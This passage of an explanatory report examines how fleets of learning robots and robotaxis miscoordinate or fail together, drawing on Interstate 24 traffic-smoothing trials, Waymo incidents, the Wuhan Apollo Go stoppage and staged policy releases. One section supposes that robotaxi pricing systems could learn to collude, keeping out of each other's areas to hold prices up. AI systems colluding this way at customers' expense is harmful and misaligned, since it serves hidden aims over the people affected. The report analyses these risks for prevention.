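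The researchers trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, did this in a simulator with a single lane. The first car replayed speeds recorded on the real highway, and behind it came one learning car and 24 simulated human drivers. Each human driver accelerated according to the formula

dv/dt = A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

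Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver wants, s is the gap to the car ahead, and A and δ are constants. The gap the driver wants, s*, is longer at higher speeds and when the car is closing in on the one ahead. When s is shorter than s*, the last term is greater than 1 and the driver brakes. Small random changes in acceleration were enough to start waves. Only one car was learning at any time, so it did not have to deal with other learners. The researchers then evaluated the controllers in a simulation with eight such groups, or 200 cars.

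The most direct evidence from the highway comes from a single car whose controller was based on a traffic model rather than learned. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that this car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in dense morning rush-hour traffic on 16 November. Roadside cameras recorded the movements of the cars around it. This evidence is weaker than the test on the circular track, because nobody could rerun the same rush hour without the car, and waves sometimes fade by themselves.

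Jang and colleagues report that the learned controllers also smoothed traffic, both on the road and in simulation. But the group tried several kinds of controller, and traffic differed from day to day, so it is hard to attribute a change in the traffic to any one controller. The automated cars were also expected to make up only 1% to 3% of the traffic.

The effect on fuel is even less certain. The cameras recorded how cars moved, so the researchers had to estimate the other cars' fuel use with energy models. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* describes later work to check such models against measurements from real cars. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* adds that the evaluation used a traffic simulation. The CIRCLES Consortium says the technology could cut energy use by at least 10%, but this was a target for the project and not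 a finding. Benjamin Seibold, one of the researchers, says in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the cars will not eliminate congestion, though he expects steadier rides and significant fuel savings for everyone on the road.

Later simulations suggest that more automated cars could have a large effect. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) simulated 20 cars behind a lead car whose speeds came from the same highway. Replacing three of the 20 human drivers with automated controllers, derived by mathematical optimisation, cut total acceleration by 82% and fuel use by 24%. The automated share was 15%, several times that on the real highway.

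The Nashville test is good evidence that a few well-designed cars can help the traffic around them, but it did not test what happens when many robots learn together. The learned controllers had finished training before they reached the road, and the researchers decided whether to switch controllers from one day to the next, sometimes using data less than 24 hours old. Each automated car also had roughly 30 to 100 human-driven cars around it, whereas delivery vehicles at a depot or robotaxis in a parking lot mostly meet copies of themselves.

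### Patterns that nobody planned

In the summer of 2024, empty Waymo robotaxis in a San Francisco parking lot kept waking the neighbours by honking at one another. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reported that this had gone on at all hours for two weeks. Waymo had recently added a feature that made a car honk if another car reversed towards it and got too close. GM Authority's *Many Sleepless Nights for SF Residents as Waymo Robotaxis Keep Honking* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the feature had been working well in the city. Another car only occasionally backs towards a robotaxi on a street, but in the lot dozens of manoeuvres a night could set off the horn, and both cars were often Waymos. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (Hope, 2024) reported that the company had updated the software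 by mid-August to stop the honking.

The honking that kept the neighbours awake is emergent behaviour, since no car was instructed to disturb them. Waymo had added the honking feature deliberately, so this is not an example of learning gone wrong. A learned policy could produce the same kind of pattern, and the cause would be harder to find because there would be no written rule to look up.

In another case, three Waymo cars blocked one another on a San Francisco street. InsideEVs describes a video in which an apparent Waymo technician gets into one of the cars and moves it so that another can leave. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, the technology expert Banafa says that people settle such situations with eye contact and body language, but automated cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several meet. Identical policies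 probably make this worse, because two cars can keep waiting for each other to move, whereas a less patient human driver would probably have gone first.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no prepared response for. As a result, the cars sometimes crowd a single street. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars following a van in San Francisco that November. The van had apparently stopped in its lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from going around it. Waiting behind the van is reasonable for one law-abiding car, but a queue of 23 becomes an obstruction.

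In June, residents of Westchester, in Los Angeles, complained instead that Waymo cars repeatedly parked on their blocks at all hours (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). The software that assigns waiting places may have sent the cars there, in which case the driving policy had little to do with it. These disturbances are small compared with citywide stoppages.

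### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures in groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents have different goals and harm one another in pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

The robotaxi cases with a clear cause are cases of miscoordination. The three cars in the standoff belonged to one company, and all three would have been better off if any one had backed up. The swings in the two-road model are also miscoordination, since every vehicle would gain if the traffic settled at 70%.

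Conflict could arise between companies. Two delivery fleets might learn to arrive earlier and earlier at the same loading bay, until their vehicles spend half the morning waiting there to keep the other company out. The shortcut example is partly a conflict too, even within one company, if the policy learns from each vehicle's own trip time and ignores the other vehicles' trip times. Collusion could arise between two robotaxi companies whose learning systems choose where cars wait and what rides cost. Each system might learn that prices stay higher if it keeps its cars away from the other company's neighbourhoods, without anyone at either company having planned it.

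None of the incidents on real roads shows conflict or collusion between robots. This is only slightly reassuring, because both would be harder to see than a blocked street, and an investigator would need data from more than one company to recognise either. For now, a company that runs its own fleet has the most reason to look for miscoordination, and it already has all the data it needs.

### Smaller and staggered updates

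The simplest remedy for overshooting is to learn more slowly. In the two-road model, halving the learning rate of the fleet with a = 12 brings a down to about 6, well below the limit. A company that doubles its fleet can therefore keep a at its previous value by roughly halving the learning rate.

A lower learning rate also makes the fleet slower to learn things unrelated to crowding. If roadworks add ten minutes to one road, a fleet with half the learning rate needs about twice as many updates to respond. Starting with a high rate and reducing it over time does not avoid the problem. Chotibut and colleagues found that a system with a shrinking learning rate can spend an arbitrarily long time in chaos before it settles, and if the population keeps growing, it may never settle.

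Updating one part of the fleet at a time can help even if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose the four depots update in turn, and each new version accounts for the traffic produced by the one before. Only a quarter of the vehicles respond to each error, so near the balanced share the error is multiplied by 1 − a × b(1 − b)/4 at each update, and the limit on a rises from 9.5 to 38. With a = 12, the share on the first road now goes from 60% to 65.8%, 68.6%, 69.6% and 69.9%.

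This works only if the company can measure the effect of one depot's update before the next depot gets its own. With a week between depots, an improvement takes a month to reach every depot. With two days between them, the company has less data to learn from, and those days may be unusual. The depots also end up with different policies. After those four updates, the first depot's vehicles choose the first road 83% of the time and the last depot's 61%. The average is right, but engineers have several versions to test and maintain, and have to check how vehicles running different versions behave when they meet.

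### Training together and acting separately

Robots can also train with information they won't have when they work. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learner estimates Q(s, a₁, a₂, …), the value of all the robots' actions together in state s, instead of the value of one robot's action. Each robot's policy still uses only what that robot can sense, so it can act when the network is down.

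Recording what the other robots were doing deals with part of the non-stationarity. A record that vehicle 1 took the side street and saved four minutes becomes misleading once the others start taking it too. Adding that 36 others stayed on the main road keeps the record accurate, and the learner can use it to work out that the detour is good when few vehicles take it and bad when many do. Estimates of what happens later still depend on the robots' current policies, so the learner has to keep revising those estimates.

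The main difficulty is the number of combinations of actions, which is 10⁴⁰ for 40 vehicles with ten possible actions each. The learner therefore has to approximate, for example by considering only vehicles that are close to one another. The company also has to synchronize recordings from different vehicles. Pedestrians and other companies' vehicles take no part in the training, and the policy may depend on behavior specific to the vehicles it was trained with.

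The nearest real-world example on Interstate 24 involves road signs instead of cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describe controllers that set the speed limits shown to drivers. The 2025 assessment could draw on 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road. Controllers trained with multi-agent methods have therefore worked on a public highway, but setting the numbers on fixed signs is much easier than controlling vehicles that compete for the same space.

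### Rewards that count other vehicles' delays

Designers can also change each robot's goal. In the shortcut example, a vehicle that takes the shortcut spends 30 × x minutes there and adds another 30 × x minutes in total to everyone else's trips. If its reward counts both, the vehicle treats the shortcut as taking 60 × x minutes. The vehicles then stop switching when 60 × x = 30, with half of them on each road, and the average trip is back to 22.5 minutes.

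Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* explains that the project's designers considered how one car on the highway affects the smoothness of the whole traffic flow, and so the fuel use of every vehicle in it. A car that optimised only its own trip would have less reason to leave a long gap ahead.

In the two-road model, however, this remedy makes overshooting worse. The delay that a vehicle causes to others equals its own delay on either road, so counting both leaves the balanced share at 70% but doubles the difference between the roads. That has the same effect as doubling a, so a stable fleet with a = 5 would behave as if it had a = 10, just over the limit. A company that adds other vehicles' delays to the reward should therefore also reduce the learning rate.

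It is also hard to measure one vehicle's effect on the rest. When every vehicle is rewarded for reducing the fleet's total trip time, each reward includes the random variation of 800 trips. If those variations are independent and of similar size, the learner needs about 800 times as many trials to detect a two-minute saving by one vehicle from the total as it would from that vehicle's own trip. A simulator can reduce the noise by running the same traffic with and without the vehicle and comparing the totals, but the comparison is only as accurate as the simulator.

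### Simulating the fleet with the new version

Simulating many copies of a policy can reveal problems that a test of one copy misses. In the two-road model with a = 12, the first update sends 83.3% of vehicles to the first road instead of 60%. This version reduces delay by 11% for one vehicle while the rest run the old version, but it raises the average delay by 3% when the whole fleet switches. The second update reduces delay by 19% in a test of one vehicle but raises the fleet's average by 9%, so a company that tested each update on a single vehicle would approve both even though they increase the fleet's delay.

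Engineers should simulate a new version in one vehicle, then in a tenth, half and all of the fleet, to see whether the benefit shrinks or turns into a loss. They should also let the simulated fleet learn for several rounds, because a version that does well in the first round may still lead the fleet to overcorrect in the next.

The computing required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Running 800 copies of a large vision-language-action model, each with its own simulated camera images, would take a great deal. A simple stand-in that makes the same choices as the policy may be enough for questions about routes and queues, but it will miss problems that start with the camera images.

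The other traffic also has to respond realistically. In the simulator that Jang and colleagues used, the lead car replayed a recording, so the learning car could not affect the traffic ahead of it. This was reasonable for studying waves, because they travel backwards along the road. It would not work for the side street, where vehicles at the back of the queue can block those at the front from getting out.

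Even a realistic simulator shows only what its users decide to look at. To predict the honking, Waymo would have had to simulate a full parking lot of cars with working horns and count the honks.

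## Finding what could stop many robots at once

A fleet can stop even if its robots never get in one another's way. Neither traffic simulations nor the fleet's average reliability will reveal this danger.

Two versions of the 800-vehicle delivery fleet could both average 0.8 stopped vehicles a day. In one, each vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the rest. In the other, no vehicle breaks down alone, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something stops all of them.

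| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 25 |
| Chance of ten or more stops in a day | about 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a 90-day trial with no stops | practically zero | 91% |

The fleet with independent faults needs a tow truck on most days, but this would hardly disrupt a city. A three-month trial would probably record no stops in the fleet with the shared fault, so that fleet would look safer even though it could block the city.

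Most fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If N vehicles each stop with probability p, the number of stops in a day has a variance of

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles' stops, from 0 for independent faults to 1 for vehicles that always stop together. With 800 vehicles, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the variance nine times as large. An engineer who compared pairs of vehicles would struggle to detect a correlation that small.

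Reliability engineers often write β for the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If that cause stops every vehicle, and each vehicle has a chance p of failing on a given day, the chance that the whole fleet stops that day is β × p. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, this happens about once in 27 years. If the company then halves the independent faults by buying better tyres and batteries, each vehicle's failure rate falls by 45%, but the whole fleet still stops about once in 27 years.

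### Listing what the robots share

Because past performance says so little about shared faults, engineers have to look for them directly. For the delivery company, the search could go like this:

1. List everything that more than one vehicle depends on, including what the suppliers depend on. Two map companies may rent servers in the same building, and two mobile networks may use the same masts.
2. Assume that each item fails at the busiest hour. Write down what the vehicles would do after a minute, ten minutes and an hour.
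3. Mark on a street map where the vehicles would be at that hour, and which lanes, junctions and emergency exits they would block.
4. Check whether the remedy needs the item that has failed.
5. Switch the item off deliberately for a few vehicles on closed ground, and compare what they do with what the engineers wrote down.

The first steps might produce a table like this one.

| Shared item | Possible failure | What the vehicles do | Effect on the city |
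|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | It mistakes steam from manholes for a wall | Stop wherever steam rises | Blocked streets on cold mornings |
| Map | A file leaves out a bridge | Take the same detour | A long queue at the next bridge |
| Cloud service | It stops assigning deliveries | Wait at their last address | Full loading bays |
| Mobile network | It goes down for an hour | Make a fallback stop after a minute | Blocked lanes all over the city |
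| Charging | A depot loses power overnight | Start the day half charged | Flat batteries by the afternoon |
| Fallback rule | A software error triggers it | Stop in their lanes | Blocked lanes, with nothing else wrong |

The fourth step is easy to forget. If the mobile network fails, the 25 people in the assistance centre can't help, because their answers travel over the same network. They may not know where the vehicles are. An alarm that depends on the vehicles reporting their own faults wouldn't go off either.

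The effect of a failure also depends on where the robots work. If 60 robots stopped in a warehouse, they might keep people from reaching a fire door, whereas 60 stopped at separate workbenches would only delay work.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The largest known case of robotaxis in China stopping together on the road happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Many of them stopped that evening, some at intersections and others in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads.

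Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video, not to the official police statement. Passengers could open the doors from the inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Videos appeared to show other drivers running into the back of stopped cars. Police said nobody was hurt.

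Passenger Lu Guanggu spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, and customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the problem to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency help system responded. In an account quoted by FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) ("Users find they can hail Apollo Go cars in parts of Wuhan"), an on-screen message promised another passenger staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, who said the network had failed, and got out.

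The police gave "system failure" as their preliminary judgment and said that the investigation was continuing. "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers. A later ifeng article, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), states that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a fallback rule that made them stop where they were. In August, ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Apollo Go reportedly resumes service in Wuhan") also referred to a "cloud system fault". Neither article names a source for this explanation.

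A broken link between the cars and Baidu's central system is still a plausible cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars stopped at once. The messages to passengers also fit this explanation. But Zhu was giving an outside opinion, and a customer service agent may have known no more than the passengers did.

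The city's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but no official finding appears to have followed. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go had still not explained the fault in early September, according to FintecDaily. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) ("Can Wuhan's robotaxi model go national?"), a long November analysis of the Wuhan business by the news site Huxiu, refers only to an "abnormal" stoppage. None of these accounts gives learning or a new version of the policy as the cause.

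If the published numbers are about right, only around a tenth of the Wuhan fleet stopped. Some of the other cars may have been parked, and the true number of stopped cars may have been well above 100. But if many cars kept driving, investigators could compare them with the stopped cars, which might have used the same server, been in range of the same masts or had the same software version. Baidu presumably has the records to check this. Without them, other companies can't tell which of their own shared services to examine.

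### What happened to robotaxi permits

The stoppage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. On 14 April, three Chinese ministries held a meeting and ordered local authorities across the country to check their own testing programmes. *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), an official account from the People's Government of Hunan Province, mentions "recent safety events" but not stopping permits.

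Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported a national pause on new permits. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing unnamed people, said companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries didn't answer questions. In May, Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) also described a temporary tightening after the March failure. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of cars during the year, but some or all may have had permits before the pause. In July, Bloomberg reported that some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

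The pause therefore very likely happened, but no ministry seems to have announced it, and reports of its exact terms rely on unnamed sources. A company that maps its shared risks should include public permission, because a rival's failure can stop a fleet from growing even if the two fleets share no software.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Residents saw its cars on the road again in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August people could hail them in three outlying districts. Service had still not fully recovered in November, when local authorities said Apollo Go was testing in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

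### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis stalled in the traffic jam that followed the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Citing NBC Bay Area, Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of charge and crews towed them away. One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

A traffic jam can drain many batteries at once because an electric car uses power even when it stands still. Suppose a delivery vehicle has 3 kilowatt-hours left and its computers, sensors and heating draw 1 kilowatt. Its battery will run out in three hours without the vehicle moving. If the company sent 40 vehicles to the same event on the same schedule, they may all be low at the same time. The first vehicle to run out then blocks a lane and lengthens the jam, which drains the others further.

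Testing the battery, the charger or the driving policy on its own might not have found this problem, because each can work as designed. The company would have had to ask what happens when many vehicles can't reach a charger. It could then send only well-charged vehicles to large events and call them back before the crowd leaves.

At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one of the cars caught fire. A shared policy that doesn't recognise a firework on the road would cause many cars to make this mistake, but two cases are too few to show that this is what happened.

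### Faults that stayed local

In the 96-robot run, 22 robots had 30 faults in total, and the rest of the fleet kept working. The fault record in *Learning from Fleet Experience* shows that 19 of these faults began with a computer or network problem, nine with hardware such as a joint or battery, and two with a robot that wasn't ready to work. Because several robots sometimes stopped together, the researchers counted faults that began within two minutes of one another as one event, which left 19 events, or an average of one every 22 minutes.

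Of the 30 faults during the run, 11 began within two minutes of the previous one. If the faults had occurred at random times, about four would have, so some of them probably had causes in common. The clearest case came at 17:17, when a computer ran out of memory and robots 44 to 47 stopped together. They did not return before the run ended at 18:30. A company can look for shared causes by checking whether the faults in its own log cluster in time more than chance would suggest.

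Local restart kept most of these problems small. Each robot is controlled by a separate program, and if that program stops responding, the system shuts it down without waiting to find out whether it has crashed or is just slow. The system then starts a new copy and reconnects it to the robot. An operator resets the table, and the robot begins a new episode. For instance, robot 20 lost the link to a sensor in its base at 11:24 and was working again by 11:37. The fleet lost only the robot's unfinished episode and 13 minutes of the robot's time.

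The alternative is to restart the whole system after every fault. The researchers estimated the share of time left for work as

1 / (1 + N × λ × t)

where N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot, and t is how long a restart takes. They measured λ at 0.0288 per hour. With ten-minute restarts, 96 robots would work 68.5% of the time, and 800 robots with the same fault rate would work only 21% of the time. With local restart, the expected share stays at 98.7% whatever the size of the fleet, because each fault costs only the time of the robots it affects.

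The recorded faults took up 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total. This may leave out some of the time robots 44 to 47 were missing, since the researchers count only three other faults as still open at the end. Adding the full 73 minutes for each of these four robots would raise the loss to only about 2%.

But the 96 robots also shared a link to the cloud, where the policy ran, and the link had no major failure that day. The formula leaves out failures of the link and the cloud. In an hour without the link, the fleet would have lost 96 robot-hours, more than 11 times the recorded loss from all 30 faults, and restarting robots one by one would not have helped. The run is good evidence that a fleet can contain local faults, but it didn't test whether a fleet can survive a shared one.

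### When stopping is no longer safe

The robot arms could stop safely because each had its own table. A car that stops in traffic needs other drivers to go around it and someone to move it, and both are harder when many cars stop.

Suppose the delivery company has 20 recovery crews, and each needs 15 minutes to move a vehicle. If 800 vehicles stop on 800 different days, each blocks the road for 15 minutes, which adds up to 200 vehicle-hours. If they all stop at once, the crews clear 20 every quarter of an hour and finish after ten hours. The vehicles then block the roads for 4,100 vehicle-hours in total. For n vehicles, c crews and m minutes per recovery, the total is roughly

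m × n² / (2 × c)

when n is much larger than c. Doubling the number of stopped vehicles therefore quadruples the blockage unless the company also hires more crews. Even this is optimistic, because the crews have to drive through the traffic that the stopped vehicles have caused. So do ambulances.

German electricity engineers faced a similar problem with solar panels, though the panels did no learning. Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. German rules once required the inverters in small solar systems, which convert the panels' output for the grid, to disconnect immediately if the frequency went above 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single house because disconnecting removed a little of the excess supply and protected the equipment.

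By 2011, inverters with this setting served more than 10 gigawatts of solar panels, while the European grid kept about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve to cover sudden losses. On a sunny day, a small excess of power could have pushed the frequency past 50.2 hertz, and all the inverters, working correctly, would have disconnected together. The resulting shortage would have been far larger than the reserve and could have caused widespread blackouts.

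Engineers recognised the danger before it caused such a blackout. A 2012 German ordinance required local grid operators to change the settings of about 315,000 existing systems, and required the systems' owners to cooperate. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, and disconnect only at 51.5. At 50.7 hertz, for example, they still supply 80% of their power. Engineers gave older inverters that couldn't do this different cut-off frequencies so that they wouldn't all disconnect at once.

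A fleet's fallback rule can also stop many robots at once. If every delivery vehicle stops after 60 seconds without a network signal, a one-minute outage halts the entire fleet, even though each vehicle can still see the road and steer. A gradual rule would work better. After 20 seconds without a signal, a vehicle could avoid entering tunnels, bridges and junctions that it might block. After a minute, it could finish the current street and look for a place to pull over. The company could also vary these times between vehicles, for example by adding random delays.

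Zhu similarly argued that the Wuhan cars should have been able to pull over instead of stopping in active lanes. According to the July article on ifeng, a draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle lost communications and failed remote assistance with on-board systems. This requirement matters even if lost contact with the cloud turns out not to have caused the Wuhan stoppage, because every operator's network will fail at some point.

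Pulling over also has limits. Vehicles that all choose the same side street will block it, as in the detour example, so engineers need to simulate the fallback with the whole fleet. The fallback rule should also depend on what has failed. A car that has lost only its network connection can still drive a short way, but one with failing brakes or no working cameras should stop at once, wherever it is.

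### One policy or several

Running more than one policy might keep a single flaw from stopping the whole fleet. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave a broader argument for variety in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers hire from the same applicants, and each can use either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm that both share. Using the algorithm may be better for each employer whatever the other does, yet the two may hire worse people overall than if neither had used it. When both use it, the second employer to choose gets the next applicant on the same flawed ranking, rather than one picked by an independent assessment of those who remain.

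This loss can occur even when nothing breaks down and nothing unexpected happens. It could affect delivery vehicles that compete for streets and loading bays, since a shared policy ranks those options the same way for all of them. It matters less for robots at separate benches, where one robot's choice doesn't limit what the others can do. In the model, a shared algorithm can still do better than a variety of algorithms if it is accurate enough to outweigh the loss.

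One argument for using a single policy is that engineers can examine and repair it more thoroughly than several. Suppose the delivery company runs one policy with a flaw that halts all 800 vehicles on one day in 1,000. It could instead run two policies on 400 vehicles each. Suppose each policy then gets half as much testing and has a flaw that halts its vehicles on one day in 500.

| | One policy | Two independent policies |
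|---|---|---|
| Average stops per day | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Chance that at least 400 stop | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 250 |
| Chance that all 800 stop | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The better choice depends on how many stopped vehicles the city can cope with. If 400 would cause delays but 800 would block the main roads, two policies make a blockage 250 times rarer. If 400 are enough to block the main roads, two policies make a blockage four times as common.

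The figure of 250 also assumes that the policies fail independently, which is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that separate programmers had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two robot policies that start from the same general model and learn from the same experience pool would probably have even more in common. If a tenth of each policy's failures also stop the other, all 800 vehicles stop on one day in 5,000, which is only five times as rare as with one policy. The average number of stops is still twice as high.

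A single policy is therefore better if the company has a small testing team, if the robots work apart and can stop without harm, or if the company can quickly return every robot to an earlier version that works. A second policy makes more sense in a large fleet that shares public space, provided the company can test both policies properly, the city can cope with half the fleet stopping, and the two policies have different weaknesses.

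Most companies can add variety more cheaply outside the driving policy. A vehicle can carry SIM cards for two mobile networks, and half the fleet can keep yesterday's map. A small, separately written program can bring a vehicle to the kerb when the main policy fails, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a second neural network. These measures also cover failures that a second policy doesn't. If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost contact with the cloud, giving half of them a different driving policy would have kept those cars moving only if that policy also had a different rule for driving without the cloud.

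## Testing a policy update and releasing it in stages

A new version of the shared policy is a possible common cause of failure, because it eventually reaches every robot. A company can limit the harm by testing the version in several ways and then releasing it to a few robots at a time. For the delivery company, the order of work could be:

1. *Replay recorded episodes.* The new version receives old camera images, and engineers look at what it would have done. This is cheap, and it quickly shows whether the version still handles known problems, such as a child running out from behind a van. But a recording can't respond. If the new version would have turned left where the old one went straight on, the rest of the recording is useless.
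2. *Simulate one vehicle.* The simulated street does respond, so engineers can see where a new action leads. They will miss anything the simulator gets wrong, such as the grip of tyres on wet leaves.
3. *Simulate many copies together.* This can reveal queues and standoffs, provided the other simulated traffic behaves realistically.
4. *Test on real vehicles that supplied no training data.* A policy may depend on the quirks of the cameras or brakes it learned from, which is why the 96-robot experiment kept two robots aside for testing. A handful of vehicles won't reveal rare failures or crowding.
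5. *Release to a small share of the fleet, such as 1%.* Real streets contain things that nobody thought to simulate. However, the updated vehicles hardly ever meet one another.
6. *Widen the release in steps.* More vehicles reveal rarer failures, and they do more damage if something is wrong.
7. *Withdraw the version if it crosses a limit.* The company should set the limits before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. They protect only against harm that the company measures.

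During the partial release, some vehicles should keep the old version and drive on the same streets on the same days. Otherwise a week of good weather could make the new version look better than it is. Even then, small differences take a long time to detect. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000 trips, the company needs about 23,500 trips with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

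### What a clean record proves

Suppose a version fails on a share p of its trips, and the trips are independent. The chance of completing n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the delivery fleet makes 16,000 trips a day, the rule gives these results:

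| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day the whole fleet could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 in 40 | 400 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 160 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 |

A version that completes a trial of 300 trips without a failure could still fail 160 times a day across the fleet. Using 1% of the fleet, or eight vehicles, the company would collect 300 trips in two days and 30,000 in about six months. A single failure in n trips raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

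Trips that resemble one another provide less evidence. If 75 vehicles make 1,500 trips a day for 20 dry days, the company has 30,000 trips but no information about rain. A rough correction is

effective number of trips = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trips in a day and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same day. With ρ at 0.01, the 30,000 trips count for about 1,900, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 625. Adding more vehicles on the same 20 days would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 20/0.01, or 2,000.

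Failures on real roads do cluster like this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, describes 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones, with one on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. A test group that stayed off those freeways on those three days would have had none of these failures, however many trips it made. For a fault like this, the number of different construction zones the test group encounters matters more than the number of trips.

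### When updated robots meet

If a share s of the fleet has the new version and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles in an encounter will have it with probability s². When 1% of the fleet has the new version, that is 1 encounter in 10,000.

To show that fewer than a share p of these encounters go wrong, the rule of three requires 3/p of them without a failure. The fleet as a whole must therefore have

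3 / (p × s²)

encounters. Suppose it has 10,000 a day, and the company wants a bound of 1 in 1,000. With 1% of vehicles updated, it needs 30 million encounters, which takes more than eight years. It needs 30 days with 10% updated, and little more than a day with half.

Crowding is even harder to find, because it takes more than two vehicles. In the detour example, the side street has room for 12 of the 40 vehicles. Suppose every vehicle with the new version takes the detour and the rest wait on the main road. The chance that more than 12 take the detour is about 1 in 11,000 when a tenth of the fleet has the new version, 18% when a quarter has it, and 99% when half has it. A release could go smoothly for weeks at 10% and then block streets within days of reaching 50%.

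The company can find such problems sooner by testing its updated vehicles together in a closed yard. Eight vehicles in a yard with a narrow lane and a loading bay would meet only one another. At 50 encounters an hour, they would have 3,000 in 60 hours. Engineers would need to vary the speeds, light and parked cars, since 3,000 repeats of one encounter prove little. They would also need more than eight vehicles to test the side street.

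After the yard tests, the company could update all the vehicles at one depot instead of a quarter of the vehicles at each. Most encounters around that depot would then be between updated vehicles. But one neighbourhood would bear all the risk, and its streets may not be typical.

### Old and new versions on the same street

A staged release also creates encounters between robots running the old policy and robots running the new one, which won't happen once the whole fleet is updated. Suppose two delivery vehicles meet on a hill where parked cars leave room for only one. Under the old policy, the vehicle going uphill waits, while under the new policy, the vehicle going downhill waits. If only one of them has been updated, both could wait or both could drive into the gap.

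| Going uphill | Going downhill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old, waits | Old, goes | They pass |
| New, goes | New, waits | They pass |
| Old, waits | New, waits | Both wait |
| New, goes | Old, goes | They meet in the gap |

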